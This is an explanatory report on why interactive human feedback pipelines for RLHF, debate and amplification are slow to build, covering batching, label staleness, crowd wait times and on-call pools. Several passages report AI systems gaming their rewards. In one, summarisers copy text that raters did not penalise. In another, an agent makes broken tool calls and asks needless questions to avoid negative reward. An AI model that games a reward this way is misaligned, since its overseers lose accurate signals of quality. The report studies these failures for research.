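# Human feedback pipelines for RLHF and scalable oversight: why interactive ones are slow to build and what would speed them up

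## What a human feedback pipeline does, and what interactive methods add

A human feedback pipeline is the system of people and software used to collect human judgements and train an AI model on them. Someone selects outputs that need judging, a rater gives an answer, and the answer becomes training data. Raters are people paid to compare, score, correct or write model outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that depends on such a pipeline. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release.

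Most of these pipelines run in batches. A developer sends a fixed set of outputs to raters, the labels come back hours or days later, and training follows. Debate, iterated amplification and factored cognition, all proposals from AI safety research, need more than this because they split the judging of a hard question into several steps, and a later step often depends on the answer to an earlier one. All three belong to scalable oversight, which BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches a course on AI alignment, describes as techniques that help people give accurate feedback on complex tasks. BlueDot adds that the field has no clear consensus on exactly what the term covers.

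### RLHF in three steps

People compare pairs of model outputs and say which they prefer. A reward model learns from those comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. The model being trained then produces many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Pipelines use a reward model because human time is scarce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, where an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. Paying people to score all of it would have cost far too much. The reward model did most of the scoring, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons,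 which took less than an hour.

The arithmetic is simple. The reward model gives each of two clips a score, r(A) and r(B), by adding up the reward it predicts at each moment of the clip. It then converts the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

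Lambert divides the steps slightly differently for language models. A developer first trains a model that can follow users' questions, then collects preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model. In either version, a rater can make each judgement without knowing the others. For example, someone comparing clips 40 and 41 doesn't need to know what anyone thought of clips 38 and 39.

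### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem of answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to spot. It proposes a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters don't discuss the beaches, the summer temperatures or the case for Hawaii. If both debaters are strong, they pick out the line of argument that decides the answer, and the judge has to follow only that one.

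In theory, the extra turns extend what a limited judge can supervise. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm. If it answers questions directly, it can solve problems in the complexity class P. If it checks a solution that someone else found, it can handle problems in NP. If it judges a long debate between perfect players, it can handle problems in PSPACE, which include perfect play in games such as Go with a limit on the number of moves. They offer this only as an analogy. Whether debate works with people depends on whether it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, which is an empirical question.

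In the debate protocol, the judge gives only one verdict, based on a transcript, at the end. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the same sequence. The judge may never see the whole question, because the agents can reveal small parts of a long document or a huge image as they argue. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts and using it to decide most debates.

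### Amplification and factored cognition

Iterated amplification gives the person more to do. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a human expert, H, and a model, X, which starts out answering at random. H receives a question, writes a subquestion that would help, and reads X's answer to it. After a fixed number of rounds, H answers the original question. X then learns to predict the answers H reaches with its help. As X improves, H can rely on it for harder subquestions, which improves the answers X learns from.

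Suppose the question is what the largest risks are in carrying out a design, and the design document is a hundred pages long. H reads small parts as needed, never the whole document, and splits the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the text, until a piece depends on only a few isolated facts.

Each question therefore requires k + 1 human decisions, made in sequence because the second subquestion may depend on the answer to the first. To reduce this work, Christiano and colleagues train another model to predict H's decisions and use it to generate the training data for X. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) likewise notes that the amplified answer need not always come from an actual human. Developers still have to update the model of H with new human decisions throughout training, because X keeps changing and producing unfamiliar answers.

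The 2018 experiments could not show how heavy that burden would be with real people, because the tasks were toy algorithmic problems and a hard-coded algorithm played H's role. Even for these tasks, the algorithm had to supply tens of thousands of example decompositions, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more.

Factored cognition is the more general idea that people or machines can solve hard problems through many small, mostly independent contributions. The name comes from the research non-profit Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the second level alone adds 10,000 contributors, none of whom needs to understand the whole problem.

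Ought also tried this with people and no AI. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes experiments in which participants worked together on SAT reading-comprehension questions. Each participant saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could pass on part of the problem as a subquestion. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought attributed the extra time to the overhead of splitting up the work, but did not say how much of it was spent waiting.

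The methods also differ in how long a chain of dependent steps they need. In the holiday example, suppose the judge can compare two destinations at a time. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate then needs only two statements, however many destinations exist. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. The depth of an amplification tree grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, so a thousand destinations need about ten levels if each step splits the list in half.

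### One comparison and one debate, part by part

A working pipeline needs a source of tasks, an interface, a way to recruit and train raters, a rule for assigning work, quality checks, storage and a link to training. The table shows how a comparison and a debate go through these parts. The comparison uses the clips and contractors from the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, assuming that the developer gathers all labels before training. The debate is a game for which Irving and colleagues built a prototype website. Two human debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one debater has to lie about it.

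| Part | One comparison in a batch | One cat-or-dog debate | Where the debate waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | Software takes two clips of 1–2 seconds from an agent's behaviour | A random photo of a cat or a dog | Nowhere |
| Interface | The rater picks a clip, calls the two equal, or says they cannot be compared; 3–5 seconds on average | Debaters write to the judge, draw rectangles and may reveal one pixel each | At every turn, and again for the verdict |
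| Recruitment and training | Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences | Players need to know how the game works | Before the game, if a player is new to it |
| Assignment | One contractor works alone through hundreds or thousands of pairs | A random draw decides who must lie | Until all three people are present |
| Quality checks | The reward model allows a 10% chance that an answer is random | The experimenter knows the animal and can score the verdict | Nowhere |
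| Storage | Two clips and a preference | The statements in order, any pixels, and the verdict | Nowhere |
| Link to training | The reward model trains once the batch is complete | None in this game; in the full proposal the verdict rewards one agent at the other's expense | When the debaters' next update needs a human verdict |

The second row causes most of the difficulty. Suppose the photo shows a cat. Alice tells the judge that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to lie, says it is a blade of grass and the animal is a dog at play. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. She could not have prepared that reply in advance because it depends on Bob's lie. A contractor who takes an hour's break from labelling a batch of clips only delays some of the labels, but if Bob takes a break the game stops, and hiring fifty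 more players won't restart it.

When the debaters are AI agents, most of these waits disappear. The agents can produce transcripts overnight for a judge to read in the morning, so the pipeline can handle a debate as a comparison that takes a lot of reading. Debate becomes interactive again if the judge can ask questions midway, or if researchers ask for the judge's opinion after successive statements, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to check whether debates settle. In its original form, debate needs much less infrastructure than amplification with a live human.

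Decomposition also makes it harder to assign work. At first Ought expected a human manager to direct participants to the right workspaces, but this was harder than anticipated, so Ought used a software scheduler instead. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread effort evenly across the top-level questions, and made sure subquestions were answered before the questions that depended on them.

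### Batch, online and interactive

In batch labelling, raters work through a fixed set of items, and training starts after the labels return. In online data collection, people rate the current model's outputs while it trains, and the new labels feed into the same run. In interactive feedback, a person acts several times within one process, and later steps depend on earlier answers. Online collection and interactive feedback are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse.

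The 2017 system was online but not interactive. It collected comparisons, trained the reward model and trained the agent at the same time, and it chose the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. But each contractor saw only isolated pairs, and the agent kept training on the latest reward model while they worked. Collecting labels throughout training helped. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the (simulated) labels at the start, agents learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

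Online collection also has timing problems. Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors' uneven pace left labels bunched in narrow parts of the game, and they traced irregular progress on one robot task to a single contractor who departed from the usual schedule. More recently, VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* describes a vendor whose platform reportedly supports live feedback from roughly 5,500 people a minute while models train. That figure appears to be the company's own, and it is for online collection, in which the training process requests a judgement and learns from it without necessarily involving a chain of human steps.

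Ought's reading-comprehension experiments were the reverse, interactive but not online. Participants depended on one another's answers throughout, and no model learned from them. The same is true of the cat-or-dog game. Amplification as originally proposed, with a real person answering while the model trains, would be both interactive and online, so it would have both sets of delays.

### The question a 2022 comment raised

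In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, responded to the post *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org* (L Rudolf L and Putz, 2022). The commenter asked whether there was a market niche for "more interactive forms of human feedback", with people tightly in the loop rather than returning a batch of feedback after a few hours. If these complex pipelines were quicker to set up, the commenter argued, debate, amplification and factored cognition could become competitive much sooner. A new company could hire raters through existing vendors such as Surge or Scale and put its effort into reusable infrastructure, or into interfaces that improve supervision quality, meaning how closely a rater's judgement matches that of a careful and well-informed expert.

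The commenter called RLHF "so little used" and partly blamed the difficulty of building human-in-the-loop systems. But ChatGPT came out that November, and by early 2023, according to Lambert, much of the interest in post-training (the work done on a language model after its initial training on text) was in RLHF. So the difficulty did not hold RLHF back for long. It may still hold back the other three methods, depending on how much of their delay comes from missing software and how much from the people themselves.

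## Why developers settled on batches: the record of published training runs

In the early RLHF experiments, people gave feedback while the model trained. In the 2017 robot and Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters never held up training, because the agent kept training with the latest reward model. Developers moved to batches after they tried collecting feedback during language model training.

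The timing of labels mattered a little. Christiano and colleagues wanted most of them early, when the reward model was barely trained, so they planned to halve the labelling rate each time the number of training steps doubled. The experiments were small, with 700 human comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game, which took someone between 30 minutes and five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

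They concluded that developers should interweave human feedback with training. Two years later a team at OpenAI, which included Christiano, tried this with text.

### Online and offline labels in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts (from the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (from CNN/Daily Mail). Raters from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read four outputs at a time and picked the best.

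The team compared two ways of collecting labels. In the offline version, raters saw only outputs of the original model. In the online version, they kept rating the current model's outputs, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

The online version needed a rule for how far training could get ahead of the raters. Before training on its nth output, the system had to have at least this many labels:

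l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, N is the total for the run, and T is the number of outputs the model will train on, which was 2 million. Halfway through the run, n/T is 0.5, so three quarters of the N − N₀ labels collected after training starts must already have arrived. If they hadn't, training paused, which meant slow raters could hold up the 2019 system in a way they couldn't hold up the 2017 one. The software also kept at least 1,000 questions in the queue so that raters wouldn't run out of work.

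The team then asked raters to compare the finished models on 1,024 passages per task, with three raters voting on each.

| Task | Labels per model | Online model won | Offline model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Neither collecting labels online nor adding more of them made a real difference for style. A model trained offline on 20,000 labels did about as well as one trained on 5,000.

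For summaries the online model has a clear lead, but I would be wrong to lean on its size.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that the online model's three-point lead on ROUGE, which scores a summary's word overlap with a reference, could be largely noise, because training runs vary considerably. They add that repeating runs with human raters is expensive. They describe the human comparisons as noisier still. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though the extra labels are unlikely to have done harm. The paper also gives the online model's win rate on Reddit posts as 71% in its introduction but 64% in its results.

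The comparison also left out the main advantage of working offline, which is having time to label more slowly and check the labels better. The team had expected online collection to be crucial, so it asked Scale for very fast turnaround on every label, including those used to train the offline models. The experiment therefore didn't test how live labels compare with more careful offline ones.

### Why the team recommended batches anyway

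Although online collection gave the best summaries, Ziegler and colleagues decided to stop using it. They had three complaints.

The software was too complicated because collecting labels, training the reward model and training the language model all happened in one distributed system. This slowed development, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.

Debugging was hard because the team couldn't easily change one part while holding the others fixed. They often had to switch to offline training, find the fault there, and switch back until the next one appeared.

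Quality control suffered most. Scale normally had trusted raters agree on answers to benchmark questions, hid those questions among the real ones it sent to freelancers, and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. In a live run, a bad rater's labels could reach the reward model before Scale caught the problem. The hidden questions also used outputs from the original model, so they resembled the real questions less and less as training changed the model. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

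Honest disagreement made bad raters harder to spot. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with Scale's raters about 40% of the time, while random choices would agree 25% of the time. It therefore takes many answers to distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with different tastes. For a short training run, finding good raters could easily take more answers than training.

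The summaries show how copying can go unpenalised. The online models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The instructions required raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones accurate.

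Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but accuracy doesn't fully explain this. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some raters mainly checked for copying because it let them work quickly. The team didn't notice that it was rewarding copying, and partly blamed online collection. Batches would have given someone time to read the outputs and rewrite the instructions before the next round, though they wouldn't have fixed the instructions by themselves.

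Another accident supports the opposite conclusion. A coding error reversed the reward, so training pushed the model towards the text raters liked least while keeping it fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training ended. They suggested letting any rater stop a run, as workers can on Toyota's production line. That only works if raters see the current model's outputs during training.

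For future work, Ziegler and colleagues recommended this procedure:

1. Sample outputs from the original model and collect a batch of labels on them.
2. Train the reward model on that batch.
3. Freeze the reward model and train the language model against it.
4. Sample outputs from the new language model, collect another batch, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and return to step 3.

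In a batch pipeline, each step finishes before the next begins, so developers can rerun one step without changing the others, and reviewers have time to check the labels properly. Developers still collect new labels as the model changes, but in batches rather than continuously.

Christiano, Irving and Amodei, three of the people who recommended batching, had proposed debate the year before, and Christiano and Amodei had also worked on amplification. The 2019 paper describes interactive communication between people and models as a requirement for both methods. Batching only moves the waiting to the gaps between rounds, which suits RLHF because a comparison is still useful if it arrives four days late. But in amplification, a person who needs the answer to one subquestion before writing the next would still have to wait for it.

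### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's version had a short cycle. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the company first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of an initial model's answers. It collected another 52,000 after adding a filter, which usually sampled 16 answers and kept the ones an early reward model scored highest. Then, roughly once a week for about five weeks, it trained new reward models and assistants, gave the assistants to raters, and added the resulting comparisons to the data, which produced 22,000 more.

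Bai and colleagues call this "online" training but note that their usage is unusual, since they trained a new model each round instead of continuing to train the same one. In practice, people labelled the data in roughly weekly batches.

Each conversation within a batch was still interactive. A rater wrote a message, chose between two replies, and continued from the chosen one, making about four comparisons per conversation. Later steps depended on earlier ones, but the rater waited only for a model. Even that wait added expense, because Anthropic raised raters' pay after they pointed out that the model that sampled several answers was slower. Interactive feedback is fairly easy to collect when only one person is involved and software does the rest.

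Meta used weekly batches on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 14 batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. More than half of the 1,418,091 comparisons came from the last four. The batches grew because Meta brought in more raters and the existing ones became faster with practice.

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model during this work, so it didn't need a new version for every batch. It also used the gaps between batches to set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing its reward models, and to move from asking raters for simple prompts to asking for harder ones.

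Developers would have reason to save up raters' answers even if the answers came instantly, because each update to a large language model takes a lot of computation. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives this reason for updating the model after a very large batch of comparisons rather than after every one.

These schedules are several years old and may not match what the largest developers do today. Lambert writes in the September 2026 version of his book that cutting-edge research on training is often hidden within large technology companies. One clue to more recent practice comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In September 2025 it said that it had the data for its next training step 1.5 to 2 hours after releasing a new model, and it described this as fast by the industry's standards.

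### What batches lose as the model changes

Labels are on-policy if they are for outputs of the model being trained, and off-policy if they are for outputs of an older or different model. Every batch of labels becomes more off-policy as training continues. Training pushes the model towards outputs that score highly, few of which were in the reward model's training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, gives this as the reason reward models become unreliable at high scores. It describes repeated rounds of human labelling as an effective but expensive and slow remedy.

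Bai and colleagues give an example of reward models misjudging unfamiliar text. One answer to a question about how US presidential elections work was an admission of not knowing. The other was confident and well written but wrong in places, including a claim that there are 270 electors in total (there are 538). The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. This may have happened because Anthropic's researchers wrote both answers, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models.

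The best evidence from real raters that fresh labels help comes from a controlled experiment in the same work. Bai and colleagues trained two assistants with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons of the initial model's answers, while the second used equal shares from the initial model, the model that picked from several answers, and the weekly RLHF models. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant.

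Some of that advantage may have other causes. A third of the second assistant's data came from picking the best of several answers, which needs no weekly retraining. The group of raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. Both assistants learned from batches, so the experiment supports refreshing labels between rounds but doesn't show any benefit from collecting them continuously.

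Simulations can isolate the effect of old labels better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds with a large reward model in place of the raters, and Christiano and colleagues also used simulated labels to compare early with continuous collection. But a simulated rater responds immediately and never needs replacing, so these experiments omit most of the difficulties of live collection in 2019.

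Fresh labels also become harder to produce as models improve. Anthropic's final reward model predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time for the initial model's answers, but only 67% for the weekly models' answers. Meta's raters increasingly marked one answer as only negligibly better than the other, or said they were unsure. A late comparison probably takes at least as long to make as an early one and gives the developer less information.

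Developers also have reason to keep old data. Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat only on outputs sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming lines. They then added the best outputs from all earlier versions and report that this fixed the problem.

Developers can also limit how far the model moves. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the new model, π, gave an output a higher probability than the original model, ρ, had:

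R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

A larger β keeps the model closer to the outputs that raters have already judged, but it also limits how much the model can learn from their judgments.

### Training without a waiting rater

The same penalty leads to a method that does without the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues note that the model with the best possible penalised reward gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two models:

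r(y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + c

The constant c depends on the prompt but not on the output, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting this reward into the formula for human choices that Christiano and colleagues used gives:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B))]))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until this formula makes people's recorded choices as likely as possible. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The formula then gives a 67% chance that a rater prefers A. If raters chose A, further training increases A's probability relative to B's.

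In its basic form, DPO needs only a file of finished comparisons. The model doesn't generate anything during training, so raters have nothing new to compare. This makes batches even more convenient, but the labels still go out of date. A developer who wants on-policy labels has to sample from the new model and collect another batch.

With AI feedback, a model judge rather than a person compares the outputs and picks one. Because the judge is software, it can do this throughout training, on the current model's outputs. Debate researchers use model judges for much the same reason. People can still contribute beforehand by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply, and Lambert's book treats rubrics written for individual prompts as a form of AI feedback. The developer gets on-policy labels without waiting for human labelers, but the quality of those labels depends on how well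 the judge's decisions match those of a careful expert.

Some tasks don't even need a model judge, because a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on code, and turn the result into a reward. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as the newest type of post-training. In his account, RLHF is now one part of post-training and mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

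These methods probably weakened the commercial case for building live human pipelines. Developers who need feedback within seconds can often get it from software, and when they need people, they can usually wait for the next batch. These methods help less with the problems that debate and amplification address. If nobody can write a program to check an answer, and people don't yet know whether to trust a model's verdict on it, a person still has to work through the question.

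### Products that learn from their users

Developers do retrain a few products on human behaviour several times a day. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Cursor says that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. At that rate, Tab gets as many requests in about five minutes as Meta collected comparisons in 14 weeks, though not every request leads to a visible suggestion.

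Cursor reports in the same post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Some of that rise could come from showing fewer doubtful suggestions, which users may want, rather than from writing better code.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's use of the current version. Cursor turns these into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours and keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

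So fast online training on human reactions is possible, and Cursor's software handles several of the steps that troubled OpenAI in 2019. Cursor doesn't have to recruit people and keep them available, because its users are already using it for their own work, but a research team testing a new debate protocol doesn't have millions of users.

Each reaction also carries much less information than a rater's judgment. A rater has instructions and can take time to compare alternatives, while a Tab user sees one suggestion and either accepts it or keeps typing. The user might reject good code because they have changed their mind, or accept a bug because the line looks right.

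Training on such reactions can go wrong as it did with OpenAI's summaries. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Cursor reported that Composer learned to make broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The same summary reports modest gains, with Composer's edits surviving 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is a better sign of quality than whether someone accepted it, but it takes longer to find out. A bug might take weeks to surface, and by then Cursor could have replaced the model dozens of times on a five-hour cycle.

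## How long people keep a process waiting: models and measurements

Unlike Cursor, a team running debates or amplification with people usually has to find those people first. In measurements on online marketplaces, finding someone takes much longer than the task itself.

*Tuning Crowdsourced Human Computation* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) splits the delay into waiting time, from when a requester posts a task until a worker accepts it, and working time, from then until the answer comes back. In this model, higher pay shortens the waiting time because more of the workers who see the task accept it. Pay doesn't change the working time, which depends on how hard the task is.

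### Dependent steps

Suppose a process has d steps, and each step needs the answer to the one before. If each step waits w minutes for a person, who then works for t minutes, the whole process takes:

T = d × (w + t)

In a debate between AI agents, a judge might ask three questions along the way and then give a verdict. If each of these four steps takes the judge 10 minutes, the judging takes 40 minutes in total, and the agents' writing time is small enough to ignore. The whole debate then takes 12 hours 40 minutes if each step waits three hours for a judge, but 44 minutes if each waits one minute.

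The number of workers doesn't appear in the formula. A hundred judges could handle a hundred debates at once, but each debate would still take 12 hours 40 minutes. In batch labelling, a hundred raters can finish a large set of comparisons nearly a hundred times faster than one rater.

Real waits vary, and a batch isn't finished until its slowest task is, so posting tasks in parallel saves less time than it would if every wait were the same. Cao and colleagues assume that waits follow an exponential distribution, in which a worker is equally likely to accept an open task at any moment. If the average wait is three hours and a team posts four independent tasks together, workers accept the last one after an average of 6 hours 15 minutes, which is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) hours. If the team posts the tasks one after another, the waits total 12 hours on average.

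Higher pay shortens waits, but only up to a point. Cao and colleagues assume that the acceptance rate rises linearly with the price offered. A raise that doubled the rate would cut a three-hour wait to 90 minutes and the four-step debate to 6 hours 40 minutes. Doubling the rate again would cut the debate to 3 hours 40 minutes. No raise could get the debate below 40 minutes. In their simulations where workers responded strongly to price, waits soon became so short that paying more was pointless.

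### Measured waits on crowd marketplaces

The three-hour wait is only an illustration. *CLAMShell* (Haas, Wang and colleagues, 2015) measured real waits for about 60,000 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where workers labelled abstracts of medical publications. A worker picked up the median task after 36 minutes and finished it in 4 minutes. At those speeds, four dependent steps would take 2 hours 40 minutes.

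The medians don't show the slow cases, which matter more in a chain of tasks. One task in ten took over an hour after someone accepted it. If slow tasks occur independently, a chain of four has a 34% chance of containing at least one slow task, and a chain of ten has a 65% chance. Choosing workers with a fast average doesn't fully solve this, because even people who averaged about a minute sometimes took an hour or more.

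*Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017) analyses the records of another large marketplace and also finds that tasks spend much longer waiting for workers than being worked on. Workers took nearly five minutes on tasks with text boxes and two minutes on tasks without them. The median wait was 23 minutes for tasks that prominently displayed an example of what to do and 1 hour 45 minutes for tasks that didn't.

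A team could add an example in an afternoon, but doing so may not cut the wait fourfold. Only 93 of the roughly 2,900 groups of tasks had examples, and requesters who write them probably take more care in other ways too. The waits also include time that tasks spent behind others in the same batch, so a single debate step might not wait as long.

Both studies are about a decade old and cover simple tasks that many people could do. A team that needs an organic chemist would probably wait longer than one that needs somebody to label an abstract.

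### Paying people to wait

A team can avoid most of the wait by recruiting people before it has a task for them. In what the research literature calls a retainer pool, the team pays workers to stay on call so that they can start within seconds or minutes.

*Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (Bernstein, Karger, Miller and colleagues, 2012) uses queueing theory to work out how many people such a pool needs. In the model, each request takes one worker out of the pool, and the system immediately starts looking for a replacement. If requests empty the pool before replacements arrive, the next request has to wait while the system recruits someone for it.

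The model uses five quantities:

- λ is the average number of requests per hour.
- μ is the rate at which recruitment fills an empty place, so 1/μ is the average time needed to replace a worker.
- ρ = λ/μ is the average number of requests that arrive in the time it takes to replace one worker.
- c is the number of places in the pool.
- s is the hourly pay for waiting.

The chance that a request finds the pool empty comes from Erlang's loss formula, which also gives the chance that a telephone caller finds every line busy. Here an empty place in the pool plays the part of a busy line:

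π(c) = (ρᶜ/c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρᶜ/c!)

Each term in the denominator stands for a possible number of empty places, from none to all c of them. Two more results follow:

Expected wait = π(c)/μ

Average number of idle workers = c − ρ(1 − π(c))

Multiplying the average number of idle workers by s gives the idle pay per hour.

Suppose a team makes five requests an hour for an expert judge and needs 30 minutes to replace each judge, so ρ = 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. For a pool of six judges, the top of Erlang's formula is 2.5⁶/720, or about 0.34, and the bottom is about 12.0. The chance of an empty pool is therefore 2.8%. With five judges it would be 7.0%, so six is the smallest pool that keeps the chance under 5%.

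A judge is available immediately for about 97% of requests, and the rest wait half an hour on average. The expected wait is therefore 2.8% of 30 minutes, or 51 seconds, which is close to the one-minute wait in the 44-minute debate, though hardly any request waits about that long. A debate that needs a judge four separate times has about an 11% chance of at least one long wait.

This speed is expensive because, on average, 6 − 2.5 × 0.972 = 3.57 judges are idle. At an assumed $100 an hour per judge, the team spends $357 an hour on idle time, or about $71 per request. The 10 minutes of judging per request cost only $17. If each of the debate's four steps requires a separate request, idle time costs about $286 per debate.

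The cost per request depends heavily on how busy the pool is. The table uses the same 30-minute replacement time and $100 wage, and shows the smallest pool with less than a 5% chance of being empty.

| Requests per hour | ρ | Judges needed | Chance of an empty pool | Average number idle | Idle pay per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.3% | 2.5 | $251 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.8% | 3.6 | $71 |
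| 10 | 5 | 9 | 3.7% | 4.2 | $42 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 3.6% | 5.4 | $27 |

Two teams that each make five requests an hour need twelve judges if they run separate pools but only nine if they share one, which cuts idle pay from $71 to $42 per request. This works because the teams are rarely busy at the same time, so one can use judges the other doesn't need. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that the number of spare workers grows only with the square root of the number of teams.

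This supports the 2022 commenter's suggestion of a new company serving several research groups. A group with one request an hour would pay $251 for waiting time per request, which is hard to justify for a ten-minute judgement. A company with twenty such customers could reduce that cost to $27 if the customers wanted the same kind of judges at the same times of day.

### Whether people come when called

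Erlang's formula assumes that everyone in the pool responds. In a 2011 experiment, Bernstein's group let on-call workers do other jobs while they waited, then called them back with a pop-up and a sound. They usually started work within two to three seconds. The group estimated that it could keep workers on call for $0.30 an hour.

The 2012 work made the response faster still by calling workers before a task arrived. Fifty people played 373 rounds of a game in which they clicked on a picture of a mole. After answering the alert, they watched a loading screen for up to 20 seconds. They typically began moving the mouse 500 milliseconds after the mole appeared. Without the early call, the median time from the alert to the first movement was 1.36 seconds.

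Bernstein and colleagues point out that people may pay less attention to tasks less fun than this game. The extra speed matters for a camera that uses a crowd to choose the best moment to photograph, but makes no practical difference to a judge who is about to spend 10 minutes reading a debate.

Workers who don't respond to the alert are a bigger problem. In the 2011 experiment, 10–20% of those on call never responded. If 10% of judges fail to respond, the six-judge pool misses about 13% of requests, and even a pool of a thousand would miss 10%, because adding judges makes an empty pool less likely but doesn't make any one judge more reliable. Bernstein and colleagues suggest calling a second person if the first doesn't answer quickly. If the two fail independently, the chance that neither responds is 1% when each fails 10% of the time, and 4% when each fails 20% of the time.

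### Chorus: a field test

The longest test of these ideas was Chorus, a chat assistant whose replies came from Mechanical Turk workers. When a user sent a message, workers proposed replies and voted on them, and the software sent back the winners. Each step in a conversation depends on the one before it, so the user had to wait for the workers before continuing.

*Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes the first month, when 59 people held 320 conversations. Workers on call had to promise to respond within 20 seconds, and the team paid them $0.20 for 30 minutes whether or not a task came. The team calculated that keeping ten people on call around the clock would cost $115.20 a day, including Amazon's fee. At about ten conversations a day, waiting alone would have cost over $11 per conversation.

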